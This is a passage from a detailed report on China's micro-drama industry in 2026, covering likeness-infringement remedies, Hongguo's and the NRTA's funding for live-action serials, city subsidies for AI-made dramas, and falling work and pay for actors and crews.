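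An injunction solves only part of this problem, because the applicant still has to submit evidence. Article 12 requires developers to disclose how they trained a model, but that rule applies to copyright. Article 4 does not require a studio to hand over its prompts in a dispute about a face. A judge could draw an inference from a studio's refusal, but a clear rule would be more useful to someone who can't afford a long case.

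Damages can be small too. The Civil Code bases them on the victim's loss or the infringer's gain. An unknown performer may have lost very little income, whereas a star can point to the fees advertisers pay for his face. When a court cannot establish the loss or the gain in an online case, it can set an amount of up to 500,000 yuan.

Damages based on the infringer's gain may also be small. At recent platform rates of 5 to 10 yuan per 10,000 views, a serial with a million views earns 500 to 1,000 yuan from those payments. A performer whose face the studio used without permission would probably spend more than that on a lawyer. She can ask for reasonable legal costs, an apology and, if her distress was serious, compensation for it, but she has to pay for the lawsuit first and may lose.

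Yin won 250,000 yuan, so someone who is not famous can win a substantial sum. But her case had unusual advantages. She was a professional whose voice had market value, the software company had built a commercial product from it, and she could trace the recordings through a chain of companies. A woman who posted a few photographs online might have none of these advantages.

Companies can also use the courts to protect voices. In September 2026 a Shanghai court decided the city's first unfair-competition case about AI voice imitation. The operator of a well-known game had sued an information technology company. Legal Daily reported that identifiability was again central to the decision. A film company whose character has a famous voice might be able to bring a similar case.

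For most people, a platform's penalties may matter more than damages. A studio working at the pace of the larger Hangzhou firms could finish two to five serials during a 15-day suspension like Hongguo's, though it could offer them to another platform. Platforms also deal with far more cases than judges do. Bhatia, citing Rest of World, reports that the Guangzhou Internet Court heard about 700 cases of AI face theft in three years, while ByteDance removed more than 85,000 videos with copied faces or voices in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

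Zhang Peng, an industry analyst, told Chen that excessive regulation could penalise lawful creators, but he supported the guidance because infringement had previously cost almost nothing and the guidance made it expensive. The risk to lawful creators is greatest in cases like the Chengdu teacher's. If platforms removed every serial that drew a complaint about a resemblance, an honest studio could lose its work because of a coincidence. The fault rule and the requirement that someone processed the person's likeness protect such a studio in court, but a platform can remove a serial without applying either.

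Feng Anrong, a director who runs an AI studio, expected the guidance to hurt mainly low-quality operators. He said these operators sell their serials in bulk to buyers who use them to drive traffic. According to Feng, the serials largely escape routine content review because they do not rely on the usual revenue sharing. If he is right, permission checks on the main apps will miss many of the worst offenders, and their victims will have to sue despite the cost.

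## Hongguo's money for live-action dramas and the state's support plan

Most of the publicly disclosed funding for live-action micro-dramas comes from companies rather than the state. Hongguo has made the best-documented commitment, promising more than 1.5 billion yuan (about 219 million US dollars) in guaranteed funding for live-action titles in 2026. The state's plan includes themes and a target and has some legal power behind it, but few funding amounts have been published.

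### From a freeze to 1.5 billion yuan

Shen reports that Hongguo has invested in live-action work since late 2024, when it launched its Guoran Plan. The plan offers up to 2 million yuan per title. By early 2026 many studios thought the money was running out. iTiger's *AI Simulated Human Dramas on the Brink of Explosion* reports that Hongguo had stopped guaranteeing payments to mid-sized studios, and that some people who had submitted scripts before the Spring Festival were still waiting for an answer nearly a month later. On 13 March Le Li, Hongguo's editor-in-chief, denied that the company had cut live-action investment because of AI. He blamed "some mechanism issues" and promised a new plan.

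On 15 April, Douyin Group, the ByteDance unit that runs Hongguo, announced a 500 million yuan fund for live-action drama, as Xin Yue reported in *2026中国网络视听大会* (2026). In mid-May, at the group's conference in Changsha, an executive gave a larger figure of 1.5 billion yuan and said the average amount per title would rise by 60%, according to Xinhua's *Chinese social media giant steps up investment in micro-drama industry* (2026). It is unclear whether the 1.5 billion includes the earlier 500 million. KrASIA's *Douyin sets RMB 15 billion support plan* overstates the total tenfold, probably because the Chinese figure is 15 *yi*, and a *yi* is 100 million.

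The most detailed account of the terms is a June article on the technology site DoNews, which is so enthusiastic that it reads like publicity. These are the main offers:

| What Hongguo supports | Terms |
|---|---|
| Scripts in the top two grades | Guarantee of 20,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Serials based on classic books or legendary figures | Guarantee of 500,000 to 2 million yuan |
| Second and later serials in a series | Guarantee of 500,000 to 2 million yuan |
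| Serials with an original subject or idea | Guarantee of 200,000 to 4 million yuan |
| Serials that viewers pay for | Maker's share rises from 70% to 80% |
| Free serials in eight favoured genres, shown first and only on the platform | Extra share of 10% to 20% |
| The best free serials | Reward of up to 1.5 million yuan |

The 1.5 million yuan that many reports mention is therefore a bonus for a successful title, and the largest guarantee is much higher.

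### How a guarantee and a revenue share work

A revenue share gives the maker a percentage of what a serial earns. With a guarantee, the platform normally pays the difference if the maker's share falls below a guaranteed minimum.

In an invented example, a studio spends 600,000 yuan on a serial, and the platform offers it 80% of the revenue and a guarantee of 400,000 yuan. If the serial earns only 100,000 yuan, the studio's share is 80,000, so the platform adds 320,000. The studio loses 200,000 yuan instead of 520,000. If the serial earns 2 million yuan, the studio's share is 1.6 million and the guarantee makes no difference.

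While guarantees help studios survive failure, raising the share from 70% to 80% rewards only success. The studio gets another 200,000 yuan on the hit but nothing more on the flop, where the guarantee exceeds the share at either rate.

The example assumes that the guarantee is a minimum and not an extra payment. DoNews reports that makers can combine most of the incentives, but does not explain how a guarantee and a share interact. If Hongguo's guarantees work in the normal way, part of the 1.5 billion yuan is money the company would have owed the studios anyway as their share of revenue, and the real cost to Hongguo depends on how many serials fail.

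The increase to 80% also matters less than it seems, because it applies only to paid serials, and Hongguo's main business is free serials with advertising. DataEye's *2025年微短剧行业数据报告* (2026) estimates that free serials made up about two thirds of the live-action market in 2025.

The company can afford the programme. Caixin Global (2025), in an AI-generated summary of its cover story, put Hongguo's projected advertising revenue for 2025 at 50 billion yuan. The promised guarantees are 3% of that. The projection may be too high, since DataEye put the entire free-to-watch market at 53 billion yuan, but even if Hongguo earned half the projected amount, the guarantees would be only 6% of its advertising revenue.

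The 60% rise in the average guarantee is harder to interpret. If a platform guarantees 200,000 yuan to each of five small serials and 800,000 to each of five large ones, the average is 500,000. Dropping the small ones raises the average to 800,000, or 60% more, even though no studio gets more money. Hongguo may well have raised its offers for comparable serials, but it had also just stopped guarantees for mid-sized studios, which alone could have raised the average. The number of guaranteed titles in each year would settle this.

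### Why Hongguo is paying

The company justifies its support for live-action drama on grounds of quality. Le Li said in April that live-action drama lets viewers see themselves and understand others within a few minutes, and that the industry could grow steadily only if everyone supported human creative work. At the May conference, executives talked about emotional realism and audience demand for better stories.

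Hongguo also has a commercial reason to keep live-action studios in business. According to Douyin, average daily viewing of live-action micro-dramas nearly quadrupled within a year, and more than 1,100 of them had each passed a billion views. Letting the supply of these dramas disappear would be a considerable risk for the platform, however cheap AI-made ones are.

Hongguo's terms also give it control over distribution and, in some cases, copyright. It pays the extra revenue share for free serials in the favoured genres only if they appear first and exclusively on its platform. If a studio films a script that belongs to Hongguo, Hongguo owns the copyright in the finished serial. A studio that brings its own story can keep the copyright or share it.

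Shen suggests that platforms have another motive, because they must now convince advertisers and regulators, as well as viewers, that micro-dramas can mature. The conference in May came soon after the scandal over *The Peach Blossom Hairpin*. Douyin was also very probably responding to a request from the regulator when it announced the April fund. It did so on the same day, and at the same conference in Chengdu, as the NRTA announced its plan for quality micro-dramas, under which platforms were to set up special funds.

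These motives are compatible. But if viewers lost interest in live-action drama, a company that funds it to hold an audience would stop, whereas one that funds it to satisfy the NRTA would continue for as long as the NRTA monitored it.

### The AI programme

Hongguo's live-action budget is at least 500 times as large as the guaranteed funding for its AI creation programme. Lu reports that the AI programme has 3 million yuan in guaranteed funding, including a top award of 1 million yuan for one project.

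Live-action serials cost more, so it is fairer to compare the number of titles the money would fund. Three million yuan would pay for 30 premium AI serials at 100,000 yuan each, while 1.5 billion yuan would pay for 3,000 live-action serials at 500,000 yuan each. That ratio of about 100 to 1 still strongly favours live-action productions.

But Hongguo very likely spends more on AI drama than the 3 million yuan. iTiger reported in March that the guarantee for a single photorealistic AI drama could reach 3.6 million yuan, more than the whole programme. AI makers also earn ordinary revenue shares. In April, Hongguo planned to raise its total content budget by more than 40% while "maintaining" investment in live-action drama, according to the World Internet Conference article, so most of the new money was apparently going elsewhere at that point. The company has not published a total for AI drama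 to compare with the 1.5 billion.

Other platforms pay for AI work too. Kuaishou offers cash and more exposure for good AI videos, and Tencent has a competition for AI comic dramas with prizes totalling 1 million yuan.

Hongguo's live-action terms also offer a guarantee of 400,000 to 1 million yuan for a serial that combines actors with AI in an original way, if its makers find each other through the company's online matching service. One such serial could receive a third of the amount set aside for the entire AI programme. Mixed productions like this fit poorly into the NRTA's categories.

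### The state's plan

The NRTA announced its plan in April and published the details in May. According to GMT8 Press' *The State Administration of Radio, Film, and Television has released the Micro-Drama* (2026), the NRTA leads and finances selected projects from its existing funds for online programmes, provincial bureaus develop works with local character, and platforms contribute their own money.

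The plan calls for five kinds of serials: those that promote mainstream values, show the achievements of the present era, draw on regional culture, portray everyday life, or tell China's story to the world. All five are defined by subject and none requires human actors, so an AI drama about a local opera tradition could apparently qualify. At a progress meeting on 27 August, the NRTA told studios to check scripts and filming carefully but also to make good use of new technology, according to Securities Times.

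Official commentary nevertheless presents the plan as help for live-action drama. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, argued in September that cheap AI serials were taking viewers from live-action work, which is slower and more expensive to make, and that policy had to correct this. It also warned live-action makers against using official support as an excuse for shoddy work. Its claim about lost viewers seems to conflict with Douyin's report that live-action viewing had nearly quadrupled. Both could be right, because Douyin's figures date from May and cover a year in which AI serials were scarce until the last few months.

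The tools differ greatly in how much they commit anyone to do:

| Tool | Published figure | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| NRTA funding | None at the April launch | State money for projects the NRTA selects |
| Provincial funding | 11 provinces taking part | State money for local projects |
| Platform funding | At least 6 billion yuan from six platforms | A pledge by companies |
| Output | 1,000 high-quality titles in 2026 | A target |
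| Live-action sections in apps | None | Encouragement |
| Awards | 15 titles recommended for one prize | Recognition |
| Article 30 of the Measures | No percentages | A legal power |

The figures for provinces and platforms come from an NRTA meeting in June, which the financial site CNFOL summarised. The 6 billion yuan is specifically for outstanding live-action work, and would be about 6% of the 2025 market. If Hongguo is one of the six and its 1.5 billion counts towards the total, the other five have promised at least 4.5 billion between them. (City subsidies, some of which pay for AI dramas, are separate.)

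The target of 1,000 titles equals only about 0.2% of the 490,000 micro-dramas released in the first nine months of the year. Science and Technology Daily reports that Henan province alone has promised 100 a year, so ten provinces with the same goal could meet the national target. Judging quality is harder. Without a published test, the NRTA can reach 1,000 by counting weaker titles.

Accounts of the live-action sections vary. *China strengthens oversight as AI fuels micro-drama boom* says the NRTA has "encouraged" platforms to create them. Xinhua uses the word "guide", while Economic Daily writes as though the major platforms were already opening them. None of the three names a platform that has done so. A section could help viewers looking for dramas with human actors, but it would do little for those who watch the next serial the app offers.

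Awards cost little and may help with reputation. The Hundred Flowers Awards, one of China's main film prizes, added a category for short dramas this year, and festivals in Beijing and Shanghai now include micro-dramas in their selections. An award can attract investors to a studio's next project, but it comes too late to fund the winning one.

### The power to set proportions

Article 30, which lets the NRTA control the proportion, timing and recommendation of micro-dramas, could do more for live-action work than any of these tools. Its effect would depend on what the NRTA measured.

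If the agency wanted half of all new titles to be live-action, makers of AI dramas would have to cut their output by almost 90% from its level in the first nine months of the year. If it instead wanted live-action dramas to fill half the places on an app's home page, platforms could comply overnight by changing their rankings, without removing any AI serials. The second version would fit the November promises better.

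The December orders against formulaic stories show how the NRTA might do this, although People's Daily reported them without mentioning Article 30 or any percentage. The NRTA could apply the same limits on charts and recommendations to AI dramas as a class, but it has not announced that it will. At the 1 December meeting, it also promised to pursue its quality plan further. A week earlier, it had listed the plan's tools as planning, funding, recommendation by platforms, evaluation and training, according to National Business Daily.

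### Results so far

Hongguo's older scheme, the Guoran Plan, had supported more than 120 serials by August, Science and Technology Daily reported, and Hongguo had let television stations and other media show them free of charge. At no more than 2 million yuan each, 120 serials would have cost at most 240 million yuan over nearly two years.

Neither Hongguo nor the NRTA seems to have published how much of the 1.5 billion yuan the company has paid, how many studios received it, or how the serials performed. The NRTA also does not appear to have said how close it is to 1,000 high-quality titles. Douyin's high viewing figures came out with the May announcement, so they are part of the case for the programme and do not show that it worked.

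Some evidence suggests that the money influences what studios film. Jiao Xiaoyu, who chairs the production company Haifeng, said that after joining Hongguo's "thousand-title plan" the company had turned to realistic, patriotic and local stories. A filming base in Henan has planned sets of villages and neighbourhood offices for the same market. Jiao was speaking at an event that Hongguo helped to organise, and so had good reason to speak well of Hongguo.

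Half a year after the large announcements, the money had not brought back the old volume of filming. In November, Yicai reported that the number of short-drama crews at Hengdian had fallen by 60 to 70%, and in early December live-action titles were still a tiny share of Hongguo's new releases. The number of crews might have fallen further without the support. The netcasting association's high count of live-action releases in the spring is too doubtful to outweigh the decline at Hengdian.

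### Top titles or ordinary crews

The programme may be meant to fund a fairly small number of productions well rather than to restore that volume. KrASIA reported that Douyin would invest in about 1,000 projects. That is equal to about 3% of the micro-dramas released in 2025. If the 1.5 billion yuan covers only those projects, they would get an average of 1.5 million yuan each, two to five times the usual cost of a live-action serial in Zhengzhou's Jinshui district.

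The terms also favor established and well-funded studios. Guarantees for sequels go to makers who already have a series, and the largest bonuses go to serials that have already succeeded. Hongguo pays cash rewards for titles with heavy advertising spending, which poor studios cannot afford. DoNews welcomes the prospect that teams hoping to live off guarantees will be forced out.

A new writer whose script earns a high grade can get at least 20,000 yuan, and small companies can license their serials to the platform on ordinary terms. But an ordinary licence may not come with a guarantee, and a cheap, competent serial about a familiar subject fits few of the favoured types. Such serials used to keep many crews employed, and they are the easiest to imitate with AI.

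Crews can still benefit from a serial made by someone else's studio, because well-funded productions also have to hire camera operators and minor actors. But the effect on employment is small. If 1,000 productions each hired 40 people for 11 days, they would provide the equivalent of about 1,800 full-time jobs. Even shoots three times as long would provide only about 5,300.

Better-funded serials also face more official scrutiny. If a studio spends the largest guarantee in full, its serial falls into Category One, so the titles that receive the most support may still need official approval before and after filming.

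## Local subsidies for AI micro-dramas in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing

Several of China's largest cities are paying companies to make AI micro-dramas, while the NRTA promises money for live-action ones. In May 2026 Shanghai replaced its general micro-drama policy with one about AI. Shenzhen has a grant for AI serials, and Beijing subsidises the computing power and software that studios use.

### Shanghai's measures of May 2026

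Shanghai's culture and tourism administration issued its measures on 25 May, according to GMT8 Press' *Shanghai* (2026). They cover eight areas: technology, computing and data, content, public services, companies, exports, industrial clusters and training. The published text gives sums for some kinds of support and none for others:

| What the city supports | Maximum (yuan) |
|---|---|
| AI agents for making micro-dramas | 10 million, and no more than 20% of development costs |
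| An outstanding micro-drama, AI or live-action | 3 million, or 4.5 million if it promotes the city |
| A production company with steady output | 2 million, once |
| A company that sells micro-dramas abroad | 500,000 |
| A training course | 200,000 |
| A script chosen for a national programme | 50,000 |
| Renting computing power, using AI models, buying training data | No figure |
| A pilot base for AI micro-dramas | No figure |

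Computing is the main cost of an AI serial, so the missing figures matter. The city may intend to pay the subsidies through an older programme. In July 2025 its economic commission announced vouchers for companies in any industry, worth 600 million yuan for computing, 300 million for AI models and 100 million for data. A company that uses another firm's model can recover up to half the contract price, capped at 5 million yuan. The micro-drama measures describe the eligible models and data in almost the same words, so studios will probably apply for these vouchers.

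The Chinese name for the pilot base comes from manufacturing, where a pilot plant tests a process after it leaves the laboratory and before full production. Companies, universities and research institutes are to run the base together and develop methods that other studios can copy. The measures do not specify a location or an opening date.

Shanghai also wants communities of "one-person companies", in which a single creator uses AI to do a studio's work, and it encourages its satellite television channel to show good AI micro-dramas. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai to support quality development of AI-powered micro dramas* (2026) lists the districts of Xuhui, Yangpu and Minhang for industrial clusters and Pudong for an export base.

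Shanghai's ordinary maximum for a single title is still 3 million yuan. The previous policy had the same limit and offered 50 million yuan a year, as Tang (2024) reported in *Shanghai to Offer USD6.9 Million Per Year...*. Live-action dramas can still win the award, but most of the other new support, such as funding for agents and models, is of little use to studios that film actors.

Districts can add their own money. In December 2025, Minhang District published a draft policy to match city grants yuan for yuan, up to 3 million yuan. Under that rule, a serial with the top ordinary city award could receive 6 million yuan in total. The city's text does not limit the award to a share of the budget, so an AI serial made for 100,000 yuan could in principle receive many times what it cost, though detailed rules would presumably prevent that.

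### Shenzhen's grant for AI serials

Shenzhen's support plan took effect on 13 March 2026 and runs for three years, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Measures to support microdramas (2026-2029)*. The city pays only after a serial has come out. For the 2026 round, companies had to apply between 8 and 22 June, and their serials had to have been first shown between January 2025 and May 2026.

The plan puts AI micro-dramas and ultra-high-definition ones in the same category. The city's application guide requires a serial to use one of these technologies throughout, which is stricter than the NRTA's test of "mainly" AI-generated. A serial that mixes actors with generated scenery would therefore qualify only if all of it was in ultra-high definition. The application form lists both AI comic dramas and photorealistic AI dramas, so the city is willing to subsidize the photorealistic kind, which competes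 most directly with actors.

The serial must also have aired on national or provincial satellite television or on the city's own broadcasting platform, or have passed 100 million plays on a major online platform. Only about one in 200 new AI titles on Douyin passed 100 million plays in the first half of the year.

The grant covers up to 30% of script, production and publicity costs, excluding paid online traffic. It cannot exceed 30,000 yuan per ten minutes of running time. The lead producer can receive at most 2 million yuan for a serial shown on television and 1 million for one shown online. Science fiction and stories about Shenzhen can receive up to 50% more.

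A real serial shows how these limits work together. *Guixu*, a science-fiction story made with AI, came out in May 2026 and reached 100 million views, according to Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026). It cost about 200,000 yuan and has 12 episodes of about eight minutes, or 96 minutes in all. Suppose a Shenzhen company had made it and it had passed 100 million plays in time:

- Thirty per cent of the cost is 60,000 yuan.
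- The limit for 96 minutes is about 288,000 yuan, so it makes no difference.
- The online maximum of 1 million yuan makes no difference either.
- The science-fiction bonus could raise the grant to 90,000 yuan, or 45% of the budget.

*Guixu*'s actual creator worked alone and would probably not have qualified for a subsidy, because applicants need an independent finance department. Auditors also check applicants' invoices and bank records.

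The large maximum subsidies matter little for AI dramas. To receive 1 million yuan without a bonus, a serial would have to cost at least 3.3 million yuan and run for more than five and a half hours. A premium AI serial that costs 100,000 yuan would receive 30,000 yuan.

Shenzhen also has two grants for serials filmed in the city, and they pay the same share of costs:

| | AI and ultra-high-definition | Filmed in Shenzhen: tourism | Filmed in Shenzhen: production costs |
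|---|---|---|---|
| Share of costs | Up to 30% | Up to 30% | Up to 30% |
| Costs that count | Script, production, publicity | Filming and production in Shenzhen | Filming and production in Shenzhen |
| Maximum (yuan) | 2 million on television, 1 million online | 2 million | 2 million |
| Limit by running time | 30,000 yuan per ten minutes | None | None |
| Main test | Television, the city's platform or 100 million plays | Five real locations, and a main CCTV channel or 100 million plays | Company spent at least 2 million yuan filming in Shenzhen in 2025 and earned at least 3 million |

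Shenzhen does not favour AI in cash terms. A live-action serial that costs 600,000 yuan, all spent in Shenzhen, could receive 180,000 yuan, six times as much as the premium AI serial. The production-cost grant has no audience requirement for the serial itself, although the company must have released several other titles.

The subsidies for showing landmarks are more generous to AI. To receive the tourism grant, a crew must film at real locations, and the maximum grant rises with the number of shots of the city. An AI serial can generate the same buildings and receive up to 5,000 yuan for each minute in which viewers can recognise them. A minute of premium AI drama costs 800 to 1,500 yuan. The guide is unclear about whether the general limit of 30% of costs applies to this supplement. If it does not, a studio could make a profit on every minute that shows recognisable Shenzhen landmarks.

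### Computing power in Beijing

Beijing accounts for about 60% of the national output value of micro-dramas, according to a report by the city's netcasting association that Zhang Yunlong describes. The city's output rose from 33.6 billion yuan in 2024 to 58.5 billion in 2025, and the association expects more than 70 billion in 2026. Because ByteDance and Kuaishou have their headquarters in the city, the total probably includes a lot of platform income from dramas made elsewhere, and Beijing studios may not make most of the serials.

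Beijing's most unusual support comes from two "token factories" in E-Town, a development zone in the south-east of the city. These data centres supply AI processing measured in tokens, the small units of data that a model reads and produces. The first, which is privately owned, could handle 1.4 trillion tokens a day by July, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing's First Token Factory Reaches Daily Capacity of 1.4 Trillion Tokens* (2026). It serves every kind of AI business, not only film-makers. The second is state-owned.

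E-Town also offers vouchers for computing, models and data, with a budget of 100 million yuan a year for each. By July it had awarded more than 126 million yuan in total, again to AI companies of all kinds.

Zhang reports that the vouchers lower costs for small studios, but some are awkward to use because of their conditions. The computing voucher pays back up to 30% of the cost of renting graphics processors, but a small studio usually buys finished clips from a service such as Kling and may never rent a processor. The model voucher covers up to half the cost of using someone else's model, but it is for projects that others in the same field could copy. The guide names culture and tourism among the eligible fields but does not mention drama.

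A citywide scheme in Beijing suits small studios better. Its service vouchers for small firms explicitly cover AI tools for making short videos, animation, television and film. They pay up to 30% of a contract, capped at 200,000 yuan a year per company. If AI generation makes up 95% of the cost of a 100,000-yuan serial, the voucher would save the studio up to 28,500 yuan, and the studio would reach the annual cap after about seven such serials.

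Elsewhere in Beijing, Haidian district is building a cluster around the Beijing Film Academy, and Huairou, which has large film studios, runs a season of pitching events for investors. Beijing has also set up an audiovisual technology fund, according to PCWPlus' *Kína egy egész iparágat épít az AI-jal készült filmekre*, a Hungarian summary of a Reuters report from September. The fund is worth about 260 million yuan at the article's exchange rate.

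### Better dramas for sale abroad

The cities' spending can be consistent with national policy. The NRTA's November phrase "steady the volume, raise the quality" is compatible with subsidies that reward good work. In a South China Morning Post opinion piece, *Why China is seriously cultivating AI entertainment*, Harsono (2026) likewise treats the rules and the support as parts of one effort to build a new cultural economy.

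Shenzhen's conditions support this reading. The city ranks applicants by category, so serials that officials have reviewed come before those that only a platform has checked. Officials judge every serial's content by the standards for the higher categories, even if it belongs in the lowest. Companies must describe the models and software they used, and the city can reclaim a grant if a serious infringement complaint proves true. The bureau that pays the grants is also responsible for broadcasting in Shenzhen, so it is unlikely to be deliberately working against the NRTA.

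The grant is also too small and uncertain to make many studios produce more. If a 100,000-yuan AI serial has a one-in-200 chance of reaching 100 million plays and earning a 30,000-yuan grant, the grant adds 150 yuan to its expected income.

The NRTA is also interested in exports. He Biao said in September that Chinese micro-dramas had more than 80% of the overseas market, according to Xinhua's *China backs live-action dramas as AI-made micro-dramas dominate releases* (2026). Many exporters now film abroad with local casts, which is expensive. They can also use AI to make a serial look local. Li Ruoqie, who runs a micro-drama company, said his team had completed eight productions since entering North America in May. An AI serial about vampires has passed 15 million views on TikTok, and Li said such stories suit American tastes and cost far less than live-action ones.

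AI can also adapt existing serials for foreign viewers by changing the jokes, costumes and settings while keeping the plot, Hao Cheng, an innovation specialist at the streaming service Mango TV, told Xinhua. The NRTA has less reason to object when AI replaces actors in Los Angeles than when it replaces actors in Hengdian.

The income is still modest by Chinese standards. TechNode reports that TikTok paid out more than 110 million US dollars to short dramas from January to July, over a quarter of it in July. This is about 0.6% of the 120 billion yuan or more that the Beijing association's report projects for micro-dramas nationwide in 2026. TikTok's figure covers only one app and does not separate AI dramas from live-action, so it is a poor measure of total exports, but the July payments suggest rapid growth.

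### Cities competing for studios

The main argument that the cities are working against the NRTA is based on their computing subsidies. A studio gets 30% off its software bill whether its serial is original or formulaic. Beijing's service voucher would cut the views that a 100,000-yuan AI serial needs to break even from 100–200 million to about 72–143 million, making some serials worth producing that otherwise would not be.

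Most of these vouchers come from economic departments and development zones, which do not review dramas. These bodies benefit when a studio moves in and rents computing power, while platforms pay to review its dramas. E-Town aims to attract more than 5,000 one-person companies, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing E-Town unveils city's first token economy policy package* (2026). Many will not make dramas, but if one in ten released a serial each month, platforms would have 500 more to review every month.

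Several cities are competing for the same studios. Huanqiu's *恰用AI,走好精品化之路* (2026), a commentary on a state-run news site, mentions a base for one-person AI companies in Qingdao and a computing subsidy in Huairou, and advises micro-drama makers not to all crowd into AI. PCWPlus compares the cities' methods to those China used to build its electric car and solar panel industries, which became world leaders but ended up with more factories than they needed.

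Viewers do not seem to need more AI dramas. Xu (2026) reports in *AI Made 94% of China's 550,000 Micro-Dramas This Year* that the national netcasting association found AI dramas drew only 4% of "core plays" in the first quarter, when they made up nearly all new titles. Xu could not find a definition of core plays and treats the figure as a rough guide.

Even so, the subsidies probably explain little of the large number of serials being released. An extra 500 serials a month would be less than 1% of the roughly 55,000 released each month from January to October. AI had already cut the cost of a serial by about 90%, which matters far more than a further discount of 30%. E-Town's vouchers for all its AI companies total 126 million yuan, about 0.1% of one year's micro-drama revenue.

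Shanghai and Shenzhen wrote their rules months before the NRTA's public statement in September, which also weakens the charge that cities are defying the central government. If the regulator wants the cities to change their rules, Shenzhen's next application guide would be an easy place to start. It could keep the grant for AI serials but drop the payment for AI-generated landmarks.

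## Micro-drama actors and their work

Yin Jiaxuan, 25, played characters at theme parks before he moved into micro-dramas in mid-2024. At the height of the boom, he would finish one shoot and be in make-up for the next the following day, according to Chen Xi's *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters* (2026). He still takes screen roles when they come, but more of his work is now at tourist attractions and in live shows.

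In November he told Jiang that AI dramas had added to the pressure on some performers, but that investors had also cut back across film and television, fewer productions were starting, and platforms had changed their policies. He thought skilled actors suffered less. Both interviews appeared in the state-run Global Times, where a calm view of AI is welcome, but producers and a data firm cite much the same causes.

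### The jobs of 2025

*2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告*, a report by a Peking University team under Zhang Dandan, is the usual baseline for employment in the industry. It estimates that micro-dramas directly employed about 690,000 people in 2025: 450,000 in production (including writers and editors), 32,000 main actors and 207,000 extras. It also estimates that they supported 1.34 million indirect jobs in businesses such as hotels, catering and equipment hire.

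China has no official employment statistics for the industry. The team built a model from site visits, interviews and other sources, but its report does not set out the model's assumptions. The team did not count indirect workers, such as hotel staff, but multiplied the number of direct jobs by 1.95, the bottom of a range found in earlier studies of film and culture. *China's Studios Feel the Pinch as Mini-Drama Producers Pivot to AI* (Ma, 2026) cites the netcasting association's estimate of 219,000 direct and 428,000 indirect jobs for 2024. The ratio is the same, so the two estimates are hardly independent evidence of how far the benefits spread.

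The work was also less steady than the total suggests. The team estimated direct labour at 36.85 million working days, an average of about 53 days a year for each of the 690,000 people. At 250 days a year, that is about 147,000 full-time jobs. Many people had other work, and some may have been counted more than once.

The figures also leave out how hard those days were. Li Jun, a director in Zhengzhou, recalled ambulances coming three times in one afternoon and said she and some actors carried heart medication on set, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Short-Drama Boom Was Built on Speed. Then AI Got Faster*. The estimate covers only 2025. The team discussed AI mainly as a source of new occupations and expected the market to double in 2026.

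### Fewer crews in three cities

The main filming centres had different specialities. Hengdian shot about 90% of costume micro-dramas, Zhengzhou made modern stories cheaply, and Xi'an filmed quickly and had a large editing workforce.

The best figures are for Hengdian. Caixin, using the studios' own data, reported that the number of micro-drama crews filming each week fell from nearly 60 in October 2025 to about 20 a year later. Sina Finance reported a steeper fall, from 150 crews in August 2025 to 33 in May 2026, though it may have counted crews differently.

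A third figure is harder to believe. According to Yicai, Hengdian received 1,499 short-drama crews by the end of May, at least 50% fewer than a year earlier. That would mean about 3,000 of 2025's 4,016 crews came in the first five months, leaving only about 1,000 for the rest of the year, when the boom was supposedly at its height. Yicai's figures and the 2025 total probably cover different things.

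The 2025 total was 237.5% higher than the year before, which implies about 1,190 crews in 2024. If shoots are now running at a third of their 2025 level, Hengdian is roughly back to where it was in 2024, and the actors who moved there during the 2025 boom have far less work available.

In Zhengzhou, the production company Zhoutu's output fell from as many as 200 serials a month to about 30, and its staff fell from more than 500 to about 200. It also sold the three luxury cars it had bought as props. In March, Ma found two crews at a base in Xi'an that had often hosted seven or eight, but conditions may have changed by the autumn.

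State radio reported in June that live-action filming at Hengdian was picking up, citing an actress on a costume set. Caixin's October figure suggests that any recovery was small. DataEye counted 5,161 new live-action serials on Douyin in February but just over 1,000 in June, which casts further doubt on the spring rebound that the netcasting association reported. Liu Zun, who heads DataEye's research institute, told Yicai that some of the April and May releases came from existing stock.

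### Pay for extras, leads and crews

Daily rates have fallen much less at the bottom than at the top:

| Role | 2025 (yuan a day) | 2026 (yuan a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra | 80–150 | 90 in modern dramas at Hengdian, 110 for one job in Zhengzhou |
| Featured actor at Hengdian | Up to 600 | 300 |
| Ordinary actor | 1,500 | 800 for some |
| Top lead | 50,000–100,000 | About 10,000 |
| One director at Hengdian | 5,000–6,000 | 2,000–3,000 |

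(The 2025 range for extras is Peking University's. The ordinary actors' rates come from a November article on the business site Huxiu and the top leads' from another that Huxiu carried in July.)

Extras have mainly lost days of work. Shi, a 22-year-old in Zhengzhou, used to make close to 10,000 yuan a month from small speaking parts and background work. When Sixth Tone met him, he had found only one job in ten days, in a fight scene. Huxiu reported that Li Jiao'e came to Hengdian as an extra in late 2024. Her fee rose from 135 to 300 yuan and she worked on about four serials a month in 2025, but she had no work for most of March 2026.

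Mid-tier actors have had fewer days of work and lower daily rates. Those in Huxiu's November article worked only four or five days a month from March to May. If an actor went from 20 days at 1,500 yuan to five days at 800, their monthly income would fall from 30,000 yuan to 4,000. This may be why mid-tier actors' pay had dropped by more than 80% by July, compared with just over 50% for leads, according to findings by the state broadcaster CCTV cited by Chen Xi.

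Actors at Hengdian told McCarthy and Jiang, in *Quiet on set. How AI transformed China's microdrama scene*, about offers of 300 yuan a day for leading roles that would once have paid thousands. One company that had signed more than 200 actors in 2025 had ended over 100 of those contracts by July. The few actors whom viewers know by name can still earn money from endorsements, even with less filming. Micro-drama actors had won more than 40 brand deals by the end of May, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025.

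Crews have less work on each serial, and there are fewer serials. Li Jun had three days and about 200,000 yuan to shoot a 100-minute drama that would have taken seven or eight days and 300,000 yuan the year before. She kept her core crew of about 30, but around ten stunt and effects jobs disappeared. The work fell from about 300 person-days (40 people for seven and a half days) to about 90 (30 people for three days). A company can therefore report the same number of shoots while offering its crew less than a third of the work.

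### How much of the decline is due to AI?

AI clearly replaced some jobs. Wang Benzhi had accepted a job as a production manager before the Chinese New Year, but in March the company told him it had stopped filming and moved entirely to AI. The actor Xu Peng was expecting two more serials after the holiday, but then learned that the company had laid people off, cut most of its live-action projects and given several of the scripts to AI, Xinmin Weekly reported. He went home to Shandong and sold vegetables.

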